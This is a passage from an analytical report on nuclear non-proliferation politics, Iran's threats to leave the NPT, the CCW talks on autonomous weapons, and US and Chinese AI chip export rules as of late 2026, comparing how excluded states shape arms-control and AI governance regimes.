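- **A direct link:** what the nuclear-weapon states do prompts another state to seek the bomb.
- **An indirect link:** resentful states stop helping to enforce the rules, which makes it easier for someone else to get the bomb.
- **No link:** other causes, such as a dangerous neighbour, decide the matter.
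- **A reverse link:** American disarmament frightens allies who depend on American protection, and they build their own weapons.

Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament will, on balance, increase support for non-proliferation, but probably only modestly. He thinks fairness is the strongest reason to expect a link. Psychological research shows that people react strongly when someone breaks a bargain with them, sometimes against their own interests. A government that feels cheated might refuse an Additional Protocol even though it doesn't want its neighbours to have the bomb.

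He also answers the common objection that deep American and Russian cuts since the Cold War produced no visible increase in cooperation. He says non-nuclear-weapon states care less about the number of warheads than about signs that nuclear-armed states mean to keep some forever, so ratifying the test ban would impress them more than further cuts. This is plausible and fits what these states have asked for at review conferences since 1975. But it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a supporter can respond to any failed prediction by saying that the disarmament was of the wrong kind.

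One step in Knopf's reasoning seems weak. He argues that some link probably exists because "no linkage" cannot hold in every case, and he gives the example of India, whose leaders often cited China's nuclear weapons as a reason for needing their own. That example shows that a nuclear-weapon state's arsenal can frighten a neighbour, but not that a broken promise to disarm had any effect, since India would have had the same worry without Article VI.

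Other research gives more weight to security. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing a collection of studies on how nuclear policies affect proliferation, conclude that these policies have an independent effect, though often an unexpected one. One of the studies found support for the idea that allies with a nuclear security guarantee have less incentive to build their own weapons. This finding fits the reverse link better than the direct one, although Knopf's earlier work on such guarantees found that allies judge them by the quality of the relationship and pay little attention to the size of the arsenal.

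Scheinman (2021), who led the American delegation in 2022, lists several reasons why so few states have nuclear weapons: a widely supported norm against them and rules to uphold it, cooperation among major powers, and American security guarantees. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 20 to 25 nuclear-armed states. There are now nine, about as many as in the early 1990s, because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea acquired some. The nuclear-weapon states broke many promises in that time, which counts heavily against a strong direct link between broken promises and the spread of nuclear weapons.

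The indirect link is harder to dismiss. Brazil says openly that it will not accept an Additional Protocol until the nuclear-weapon states disarm further, although its navy gives it another reason to refuse. Yet about 40 more protocols took effect between 2010 and 2024, while the 2010 disarmament plan made little progress. In both 2015 and 2022, dissatisfied states were willing to accept documents that gave them little. If resentment had seriously weakened their cooperation, they would probably have rejected those documents.

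The 2026 conference doesn't settle the matter either. Some governments were reluctant to criticise Iran without also criticising the attacks on it. They may have been tired of lectures from states that had not disarmed, but the attacks alone were reason enough. A better test would compare how the same governments voted on inspections and enforcement after the nuclear-weapon states kept a promise and after they broke one.

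On present evidence, broken promises probably make some governments slower to accept new duties, but there is much less reason to think they lead states to build nuclear weapons. That reluctance could grow. Chatham House expects many governments to read the 2026 deletions as a sign that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states care about little in the treaty beyond keeping others from getting the bomb.

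### What three failures have damaged

The NPT remains in force, and no state has left it because a conference failed. Nakamitsu reminded reporters that the treaty's legal obligations had not changed. On the last morning in New York, the parties agreed to hold the next review conference there in 2031, with preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030.

The failures have damaged the political agreements built on top of the treaty. The parties last adopted a substantive document in 2010, so by 2031 their newest common plan will be 21 years old. It already looks dated because it called for New START to take effect quickly, and that treaty has now expired. Viet said before the 2026 conference that the NPT might lose its credibility if the conference failed again, and afterwards he called the result "disastrous". The American delegate asked whether it was "the end of the relevancy of the Review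 Conference process".

Some officials and analysts argue that review documents matter little, because inspections and nuclear trade continue without them. Elbahtimy calls this "self-soothing". He may well be right that governments will put less effort into the treaty, but that is hard to measure. Reported attendance fell from 151 states in 2022 to 130 in 2026, which is some evidence of less effort, though distance, cost and war may have kept some delegations away.

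The failures have not driven many states to the ban treaty, although Mukhatzhanova expected in 2022 that it would attract more, at least as observers.

Like the 2005 draft on withdrawal, the 2022 text would have held a state leaving the NPT responsible for earlier violations and kept its nuclear material under inspection. Both conferences failed without adopting these texts, so the parties have no agreed statement of this kind to rely on if another state withdraws, as North Korea did.

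### Iran's threats to withdraw

Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the NPT repeatedly since the first attacks:

- In June 2025 the foreign ministry said that members of parliament were preparing a withdrawal bill, while repeating that Iran opposed nuclear weapons (The Express Tribune's *Iran mulls NPT exit as lawmakers draft new bill, says foreign ministry* (2025)).
- That September, after UN sanctions returned, a parliamentary commission settled on a draft text (Ghana News Agency's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025)).
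- In March 2026 the commission's spokesman said the treaty "has had no benefit for us". Iranian media reported that the bill would go through "with triple urgency", but parliament had not met in person since the new strikes began (Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*).
- In September 2026 members submitted a bill to parliament's presiding board (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)).

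On 23 November 2026 Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee of Iran's parliament, said that bills to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty were ready and registered, according to the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin.az (2026). He said parliament would pass one urgently once the country's leadership decided to leave. The leadership had not yet decided, so Iran had not given the formal notice of withdrawal that Article X requires.

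Analysts quoted in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) argued in August that Iran may gain more by threatening to leave the treaty than by leaving. A threat gives other governments a reason to bargain, and Iran can repeat it. Withdrawal would end Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement, make its claim to want only civil nuclear energy harder to believe, and give the United States and Israel a new argument for attacking.

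Iranian politicians mostly cite the attacks and the sanctions as reasons to leave the treaty. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that a senior member of parliament who called withdrawal a "serious national demand" in November questioned what the treaty was still good for after the strikes. Iran also complains that the nuclear-weapon states have failed to disarm, but that had been true for decades before parliament took up these bills. If Iran leaves, the attacks will explain its decision better than the unequal bargain of 1968.

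## 2013 to 2026: how smaller states moved the talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules for these weapons, but left open whether the rules would be binding. These talks are the closest AI parallel to the nuclear ban treaty. Smaller states again relied on regional conferences, humanitarian arguments and votes in the UN General Assembly, and some of the same governments led them. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico sponsored the 2016 resolution that started the nuclear ban talks, and in 2026 they were among seven states proposing a treaty on autonomous weapons.

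### What an autonomous weapon is

The CCW's expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September 2026. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), it covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing.

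A missile that a crew fires at a particular ship would therefore not count. A drone would count if its crew sent it to patrol an area for an hour and attack anything its software classified as a tank. Software that recommends targets for a person to approve seems to fall outside the description, although critics often discuss it alongside autonomous weapons.

Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because a drone that needs no radio link is hard to jam. Opponents worry that the software will mistake civilians for soldiers, and that nobody will be clearly responsible when it does.

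### A convention that works by consensus

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty whose 128 parties add protocols on particular weapons. They have agreed five so far, the most recent in 2003. One is a 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before anyone had used such lasers in war.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on general principles in 2019 but had no mandate to write rules.

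Russia can block a protocol even though it would be bound only if it joined. It presumably has reason to, since rules that most states accept could make its own weapons harder to justify and limit what its partners are willing to buy or sell. The United States had similar worries about the nuclear ban.

### Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown

Three regional meetings called for a binding treaty:

- **Belén, Costa Rica, February 2023.** More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments called for urgent negotiations on a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, and said that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force.
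- **Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, September 2023.** The Caribbean Community, a bloc of 15 mostly small states, made the same demand. Its members were also concerned that criminals and armed groups could get hold of these weapons.
- **Freetown, Sierra Leone, April 2024.** Members of the West African bloc ECOWAS also called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty.

Most of the Caribbean states took part in both of the first two declarations, so fewer than 50 states in total support the three. None is legally binding. They also differ from the treaties that created nuclear-weapon-free zones, because the governments asked for a global ban without first banning the weapons in their own regions.

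The declarations helped show that the demand was not limited to European governments and campaigners. Many Caribbean and African states are not CCW parties, so a regional declaration was one of the few ways they could influence the talks.

### Four votes in New York

In 2023 Austria introduced the first resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The votes below are from the First Committee.

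| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Finish the expert group's text, with a view to negotiations |
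| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Move on to negotiations in the CCW |

The most important change came from the United States, which voted for the resolution in 2023 and 2024 but against it in 2025, after President Trump had returned to office. Israel went from abstaining to voting against. India moved the other way, from voting against in 2023 to abstaining in 2024. Poland, Ukraine and the three Baltic states also abstained in 2024. China abstained in 2023 and again in 2026.

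Support stayed at about 160 states over the four years, which was an achievement because the request became much more demanding. A yes vote still committed a government to little. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), and an instrument need not be a binding treaty.

The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text is a better measure of commitment. Brazil spoke for 42 of them in September 2025. A year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half the membership.

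### What the experts had agreed

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report lists measures for obeying the laws of war:

- keeping the weapons under responsible human command and control;
- limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation;
- being able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible;
- guarding against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily.

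It also says that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. But the group did not agree to any prohibitions beyond those in existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support but is not in the final text, 日本時事新聞 reports.

### Competing plans for Geneva

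The CCW parties had to decide what to do with this text at their review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The United States proposed a voluntary document, arguing that governments could revise it more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also said that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

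Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. Belgium took this position even though it hosts American nuclear weapons and stayed out of the nuclear ban talks. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable.

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
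| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia opposed negotiations of any kind. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said it was "premature" to develop restrictions or bans, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). On the first day, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and blocked the agenda. The parties had to continue informally and never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

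### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Schialer's plan had majority support early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it shrank during the last night. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed one. The supporters of a treaty gave way in stages:

- On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", which then became simply a "protocol".
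- Next came "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and then a version without the presumption.
- At about two in the morning the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, after Russia objected, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

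The conference adopted this last version shortly before five. In the final document (CCW/CONF.VII/11), the parties tell the expert group to write an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that explains how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. The group must also recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group first meets from 1 to 5 March 2027 and reports in 2028. It also works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation.

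This is still more than the parties had agreed before. In the 2023 mandate, reproduced by UNODA (2025), they had asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument". In a statement reposted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised the result but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

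Accounts differ on how far Russia was responsible for this. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans looked for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Løvold holds both countries responsible. Russia seems to have decided the final wording, but the result suited the United States, which got its ten days a year and kept a voluntary document possible, though it did not get the five years it wanted.

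Some states that called for negotiations were also less committed to a treaty than they appeared. France and Germany joined 50 states in October in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Yet the Guardian later listed both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

### Did the Assembly move the CCW?

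The timing gives some support to the idea that the First Committee's votes influenced the Geneva talks. The committee held its first vote on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, and about two weeks later the CCW parties gave the expert group its first mandate to work on the elements of an instrument. In 2026 the vote again came first, about three weeks before the Geneva decision.

Russia and the United States may have let some kind of work continue in Geneva to keep their vetoes. If the CCW had agreed nothing, the majority could have taken the subject to the Assembly, as the nuclear ban's supporters did after 2015, and the two countries would have lost those vetoes. Neither government has said this was its motive.

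But the CCW began discussing these weapons ten years before the Assembly first voted on them, and it strengthened its process by creating the expert group in 2016, without an Assembly vote. As the Assembly asked for more, the United States went from supporting its resolutions to opposing them. Pressure from the majority may have made the subject harder to drop, but it did not persuade the main opponents.

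Fighting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran made the subject more urgent. Brazil's delegate told the conference that autonomous weapons were already in use. ABC News, citing activists, reports that armed drones have struck targets independently in some cases, but that this is not yet widespread. Combat experience gives some governments a reason to want limits and gives armies that rely on drones a reason to avoid them. Ukraine was among the countries that told the conference they supported or could accept a protocol.

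The military powers' interests probably explain the limits of the decision better than the votes or the wars do. The United States said that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, but it opposed binding rules. The smaller states and the Assembly seem to have helped keep the talks going and push them towards a text, while Russia and the United States limited what it would commit them to.

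### Negotiating without the military powers

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW parties restricted anti-personnel mines but would not ban them, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, which they signed in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, and negotiators finished that treaty in May 2008.

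Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now pursue rules elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear bans, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Talks in the Assembly would also be open to states outside the CCW. On the last day in Geneva, Egypt's delegates shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-members.

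Japan, by contrast, argued in a 2024 submission to the UN that rules can be effective only if the states with advanced technology take part, and it preferred rules without legal force. 日本時事新聞 adds that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

That is a drawback, but a CCW protocol might have the same one, because those four could also decline to join it. Consensus makes them more likely to accept the rules, but it also lets them weaken the rules.

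An autonomous weapons treaty would require more of its members than the nuclear ban does, because many countries are still free to build or buy such weapons. A treaty among willing states could therefore keep some weapons from ever being built. But governments that fear invasion would hesitate to join for the same reason, just as several of Russia's neighbours have left the landmine treaty.

Compliance would also be harder to check. A software update could remove the requirement that a person approve a drone's attacks, and there is no equivalent of the IAEA to look for the change.

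The Geneva decision makes leaving the CCW more awkward before 2028. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim for a protocol, but none of the treaty's supporters blocked the weaker mandate. Governments that prefer to stay in the CCW can now say that the experts should finish their work first.

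## 2023 to 2026: who writes the rules for AI

Smaller states could influence the talks on autonomous weapons because they had seats at them, but most had no seat in the groups that issued early statements on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, compared seven of these initiatives, all from outside the UN. One was the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries signed in Britain in November 2023. The report found that seven countries took part in all seven initiatives and 118 took part in none. Most of the 118 were in the global South.

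The figure of seven means little because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could have taken part in all of them. The figure of 118 is better evidence of exclusion, because the sample also included wider efforts such as the G20's AI principles. Even so, the 118 states were missing mainly from declarations of principle, so they lost a chance to shape the language but not access to any technology.

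In July 2026 the UN held a two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. Every government can now speak about AI rules, but a few still decide who may buy the most advanced chips. That kind of exclusion is closer to what the non-nuclear-weapon states complained about than being left out of the discussion.

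### The American rule with three groups of countries

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, most of them American designs. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended the controls to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
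|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | Licences, with a national cap for ordinary buyers |
| States under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran and others | Almost none |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* gives the cap as 50,000 chips per country for buyers without trusted status. A government could double its country's quota by making an agreement with Washington. For comparison, the American company xAI put about 100,000 similar chips into a single data centre in 2024. The rule also controlled exports of some models' "weights", the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it.

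Like the NPT, the rule gave a few states privileges that the rest lacked, but it was less rigid. The NPT's cut-off date permanently bars new states from the privileged class, whereas Washington could move a country up whenever it liked. The rule also relied less on consent. Non-nuclear-weapon states chose to join the NPT and got promises in return, while the countries in the middle group in 2025 had no part in writing the rule and no conference at which to review it.

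Some of the loudest complaints came from American allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, and the European Commission argued that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland, a NATO member, objected to its place in the middle group.

Exporters had 120 days to comply with the rule. Just before that period ended in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The administration said, among other reasons, that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

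The middle group's protests were only part of the cause of this apparent quick win. Chip companies had lobbied hard against the rule, and the new administration wanted to sell more American technology abroad. It began negotiating with buyers separately, starting with large deals in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that month.

### Five countries on a new licence list

The formal replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts:

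- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and meets certain conditions.
- The rule restores older licence requirements for several other groups of countries.
- Anyone supplying chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed states.
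- Most of the January 2025 rule is formally gone, including its control on model weights.

The limit for data centres is 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a small number for a commercial data centre.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Days earlier, press reports had linked Nvidia's chief executive to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

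The five governments reacted mildly in public. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports the first responses from Southeast Asia, and other outlets cover Malaysia and Brazil:

- Singapore defended its reputation and said it was discussing the details with American officials.
- Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" to China and would examine data centres more closely.
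- Indonesia said it was reviewing the effect on investment. Earlier in the year its officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI.
- Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, said its data centres must comply (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)).
- Brazil's government was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

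Brazil has more to lose than its response suggests. The rule could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres it encourages with incentives. Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the rule lets Washington approve or refuse each sale by its own security criteria, rather than imposing an embargo.

So far, the governments have complied more than they have pushed back. They have had less than three weeks to respond, and public comments on the rule stay open until 19 January 2027, so stronger objections may follow. But they have less leverage than Brazil had over the Additional Protocol, because the United States can refuse to license a chip without anyone's consent.

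### Supply coalitions and Chinese export controls

The United States also offers membership of Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. By June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed a related statement on AI, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). The coalition's projects include $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines. In November ten members, including India, signed a declaration that protecting these supply chains is a shared task (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)).

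Membership does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore joined at the launch but still ended up on the licence list. India, by contrast, has moved from the middle group of January 2025 into the coalition and is not among the five. Its treatment resembles the exception the nuclear suppliers made for it in 2008. Countries seem to gain more from being useful to the United States than from belonging to any fixed class.

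China has started to build its own controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and the ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance.

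The Chinese draft lists technologies instead of ranking countries, so it is less openly unequal than the American rule of 2025. But a licensing system still lets officials favour some buyers over others. Its effect on the middle states will depend on which licences the Chinese government refuses.

### No AI equivalent of the NPT

As of December 2026, the great powers have not led any binding agreement that limits who may build or own advanced AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, and the United States signed it, but that treaty is meant to protect human rights and democracy. It does not divide its members into classes or restrict access to the technology.

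The United States and China have gone no further than talks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the arrangements in nearly the same words. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

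Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" actions. A single drone strike might count as a military decision but not as a major action. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

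Chatham House doubts that either the United States or China can accept an enforceable agreement now. The United States has little reason to limit its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), an Indian survey, similarly concludes that every major power put winning the AI race ahead of governing AI.

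These obstacles apply mostly to rules that would bind the United States and China. An agreement to keep advanced AI away from everyone else would not require inspectors to see Chinese model weights, and it would put fewer limits on American developers, although it could cost chip makers some sales. If Washington and Beijing ever agree on something binding, they may therefore find an unequal bargain easier than an equal one. The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals when they drafted the NPT.

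For now, any comparison between the NPT and AI rules concerns proposals. Two of them lead in quite different directions.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call for "nonproliferation" of dangerous AI. Governments would track advanced chips after their sale and make model weights harder to steal, much as they guard the material for nuclear weapons. The proposal targets terrorists and rogue states, not every country outside the leading group, and assumes that the great powers share an interest in stopping them. But it would let the great powers keep their own models, and chip tracking would presumably burden ordinary buyers too.

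The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, far fewer than leading companies already use. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the agreement but accept the same limits as everyone else. In that respect it is closer to the nuclear ban treaty than to the NPT, although it would achieve little unless those two countries, which have the most to give up, joined.

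Both plans rely on inspectors being able to count chips. That is a reasonable start, because large clusters are expensive and use a lot of electricity. The comparison with uranium weakens once a model exists, because a thief can copy its weights without removing the original. Better training methods also let developers do more with the same chips, so any fixed limit would need regular tightening. Governments that had accepted one limit would then face demands to accept a stricter one, much as they did with the Additional Protocol.

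### What other states have built or joined

States outside the leading group can discuss AI in several forums, but none of these forums can inspect a company or force a government to share technology.

| Initiative | Members or supporters | Powers | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Assesses evidence but does not recommend policy | A preliminary report in July 2026 |
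| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discussion only | One session; the next is in May 2027 |
| African Union strategy, 2024 | The union's 55 members | Guidance for national governments | A common plan, with implementation left to each state |
| BRICS statement, 2025 | 11 states, including China, Russia, India and Brazil | None | A common position that the UN should lead |
| India's AI summit, 2026 | More than 80 states, including the United States and China | None | A voluntary declaration |
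| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Promotes cooperation | A founding agreement |

**The United Nations.** The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* calls the "operative constitution" of the UN's work on AI. Both cover only non-military AI. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel went ahead despite the American vote, but it has no power to restrict what the United States does.

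At the Geneva dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, a pledge on child safety, and data centres that run entirely on renewable energy by 2030. Governments have not accepted these proposals as obligations. Two small countries, El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the meeting.

The African Union's AI strategy is the clearest case of states outside the leading group writing their own, because no great power belongs to the union. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the strategy to July 2024. The strategy encourages members to develop skills, data, computing capacity and laws suited to African needs. At a separate summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments announced plans for a $60 billion AI fund. Such a strategy depends more on money and electricity than on legal wording, and it does not give members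 the chips they lack.

In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro defending each country's right to regulate AI in its own way and asking for fairer access to the technology. Brazil, Ethiopia and South Africa could reasonably see this as a demand from excluded countries, but Russia and China also signed it, and China is one of the two leading countries in AI.

In February 2026, India hosted the next in the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park. The New Delhi meeting gave more attention to access and development than the British one had. About three times as many governments endorsed the declaration as the 28 at Bletchley, but it committed them to very little, which probably helps explain why both the United States and China could join.

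China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and will host its headquarters in Shanghai. The founding members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing in July 2026.

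This differs from the African strategy because a great power proposed it and will house it. Smaller members may still get benefits such as training, cheaper models or a say in technical standards. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China has also been courting other countries with open-source AI. A country that can download a model and run it on its own computers depends less on the supplier's goodwill than one that needs a licence for every shipment of chips.

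Joining the Chinese organisation is not necessarily a protest against the United States. Indonesia signed in July, four months before Washington put it on the licence list, so the list cannot have been the reason. Like many governments in the middle, it appears to want both American chips and Chinese cooperation. Three months after Indonesia signed, China published its draft export controls. Members that turn to Chinese technology to avoid American licensing may need a licence from Beijing instead, at least for the most advanced systems.

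## Whether excluded states could build rival rules for AI

Many governments resent rules that stronger countries made without them, but few go on to write their own. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe when they do. A group of states has to dislike what an international institution does and be unable to change it from within. The group also needs an outside option, either a forum that suits it better or the resources to create one. If it has neither, the institution carries on as before.

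States with an alternative to an institution should normally win concessions from it, because the institution loses authority if its members leave. Rival rules appear when that bargaining fails. The institution's defenders may not believe the threat to leave, or a state with a veto may prefer a rival institution to a concession. The nuclear ban treaty, adopted in 2017, seems to fit the second explanation. The nuclear-weapon states had years of warning from the conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, but still offered very little on disarmament.

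Morse and Keohane describe a case that is useful for thinking about AI. In 2009, Germany and other governments that thought the International Energy Agency focused too much on fossil fuels founded a separate agency for renewable energy. The United States opposed it at first, but by 2013 had signed up along with more than 100 other states. A rival institution can evidently attract its opponents if it offers something they want.

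The other case went badly for weaker states. In the 1980s developing countries used their votes in the UN's intellectual property organisation to resist stricter patent rules. The United States and other rich countries moved the subject into world trade talks, where developing countries accepted the new rules rather than lose the benefits of lower tariffs. Powerful states can change forums too, and in an AI agreement they could make access to chips conditional on accepting their rules, as they did with lower tariffs.

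Morse and Keohane expect a coalition of weak states to manage only a "symbolic challenge" at first, though this may change opinions over time. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that a rival institution can bring concessions later, because the sacrifices its members make to create it prove that they are serious. If so, the ban treaty was a weak signal, because most of its members had already renounced nuclear weapons and gave up almost nothing by joining.

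### A campaign built by weak states

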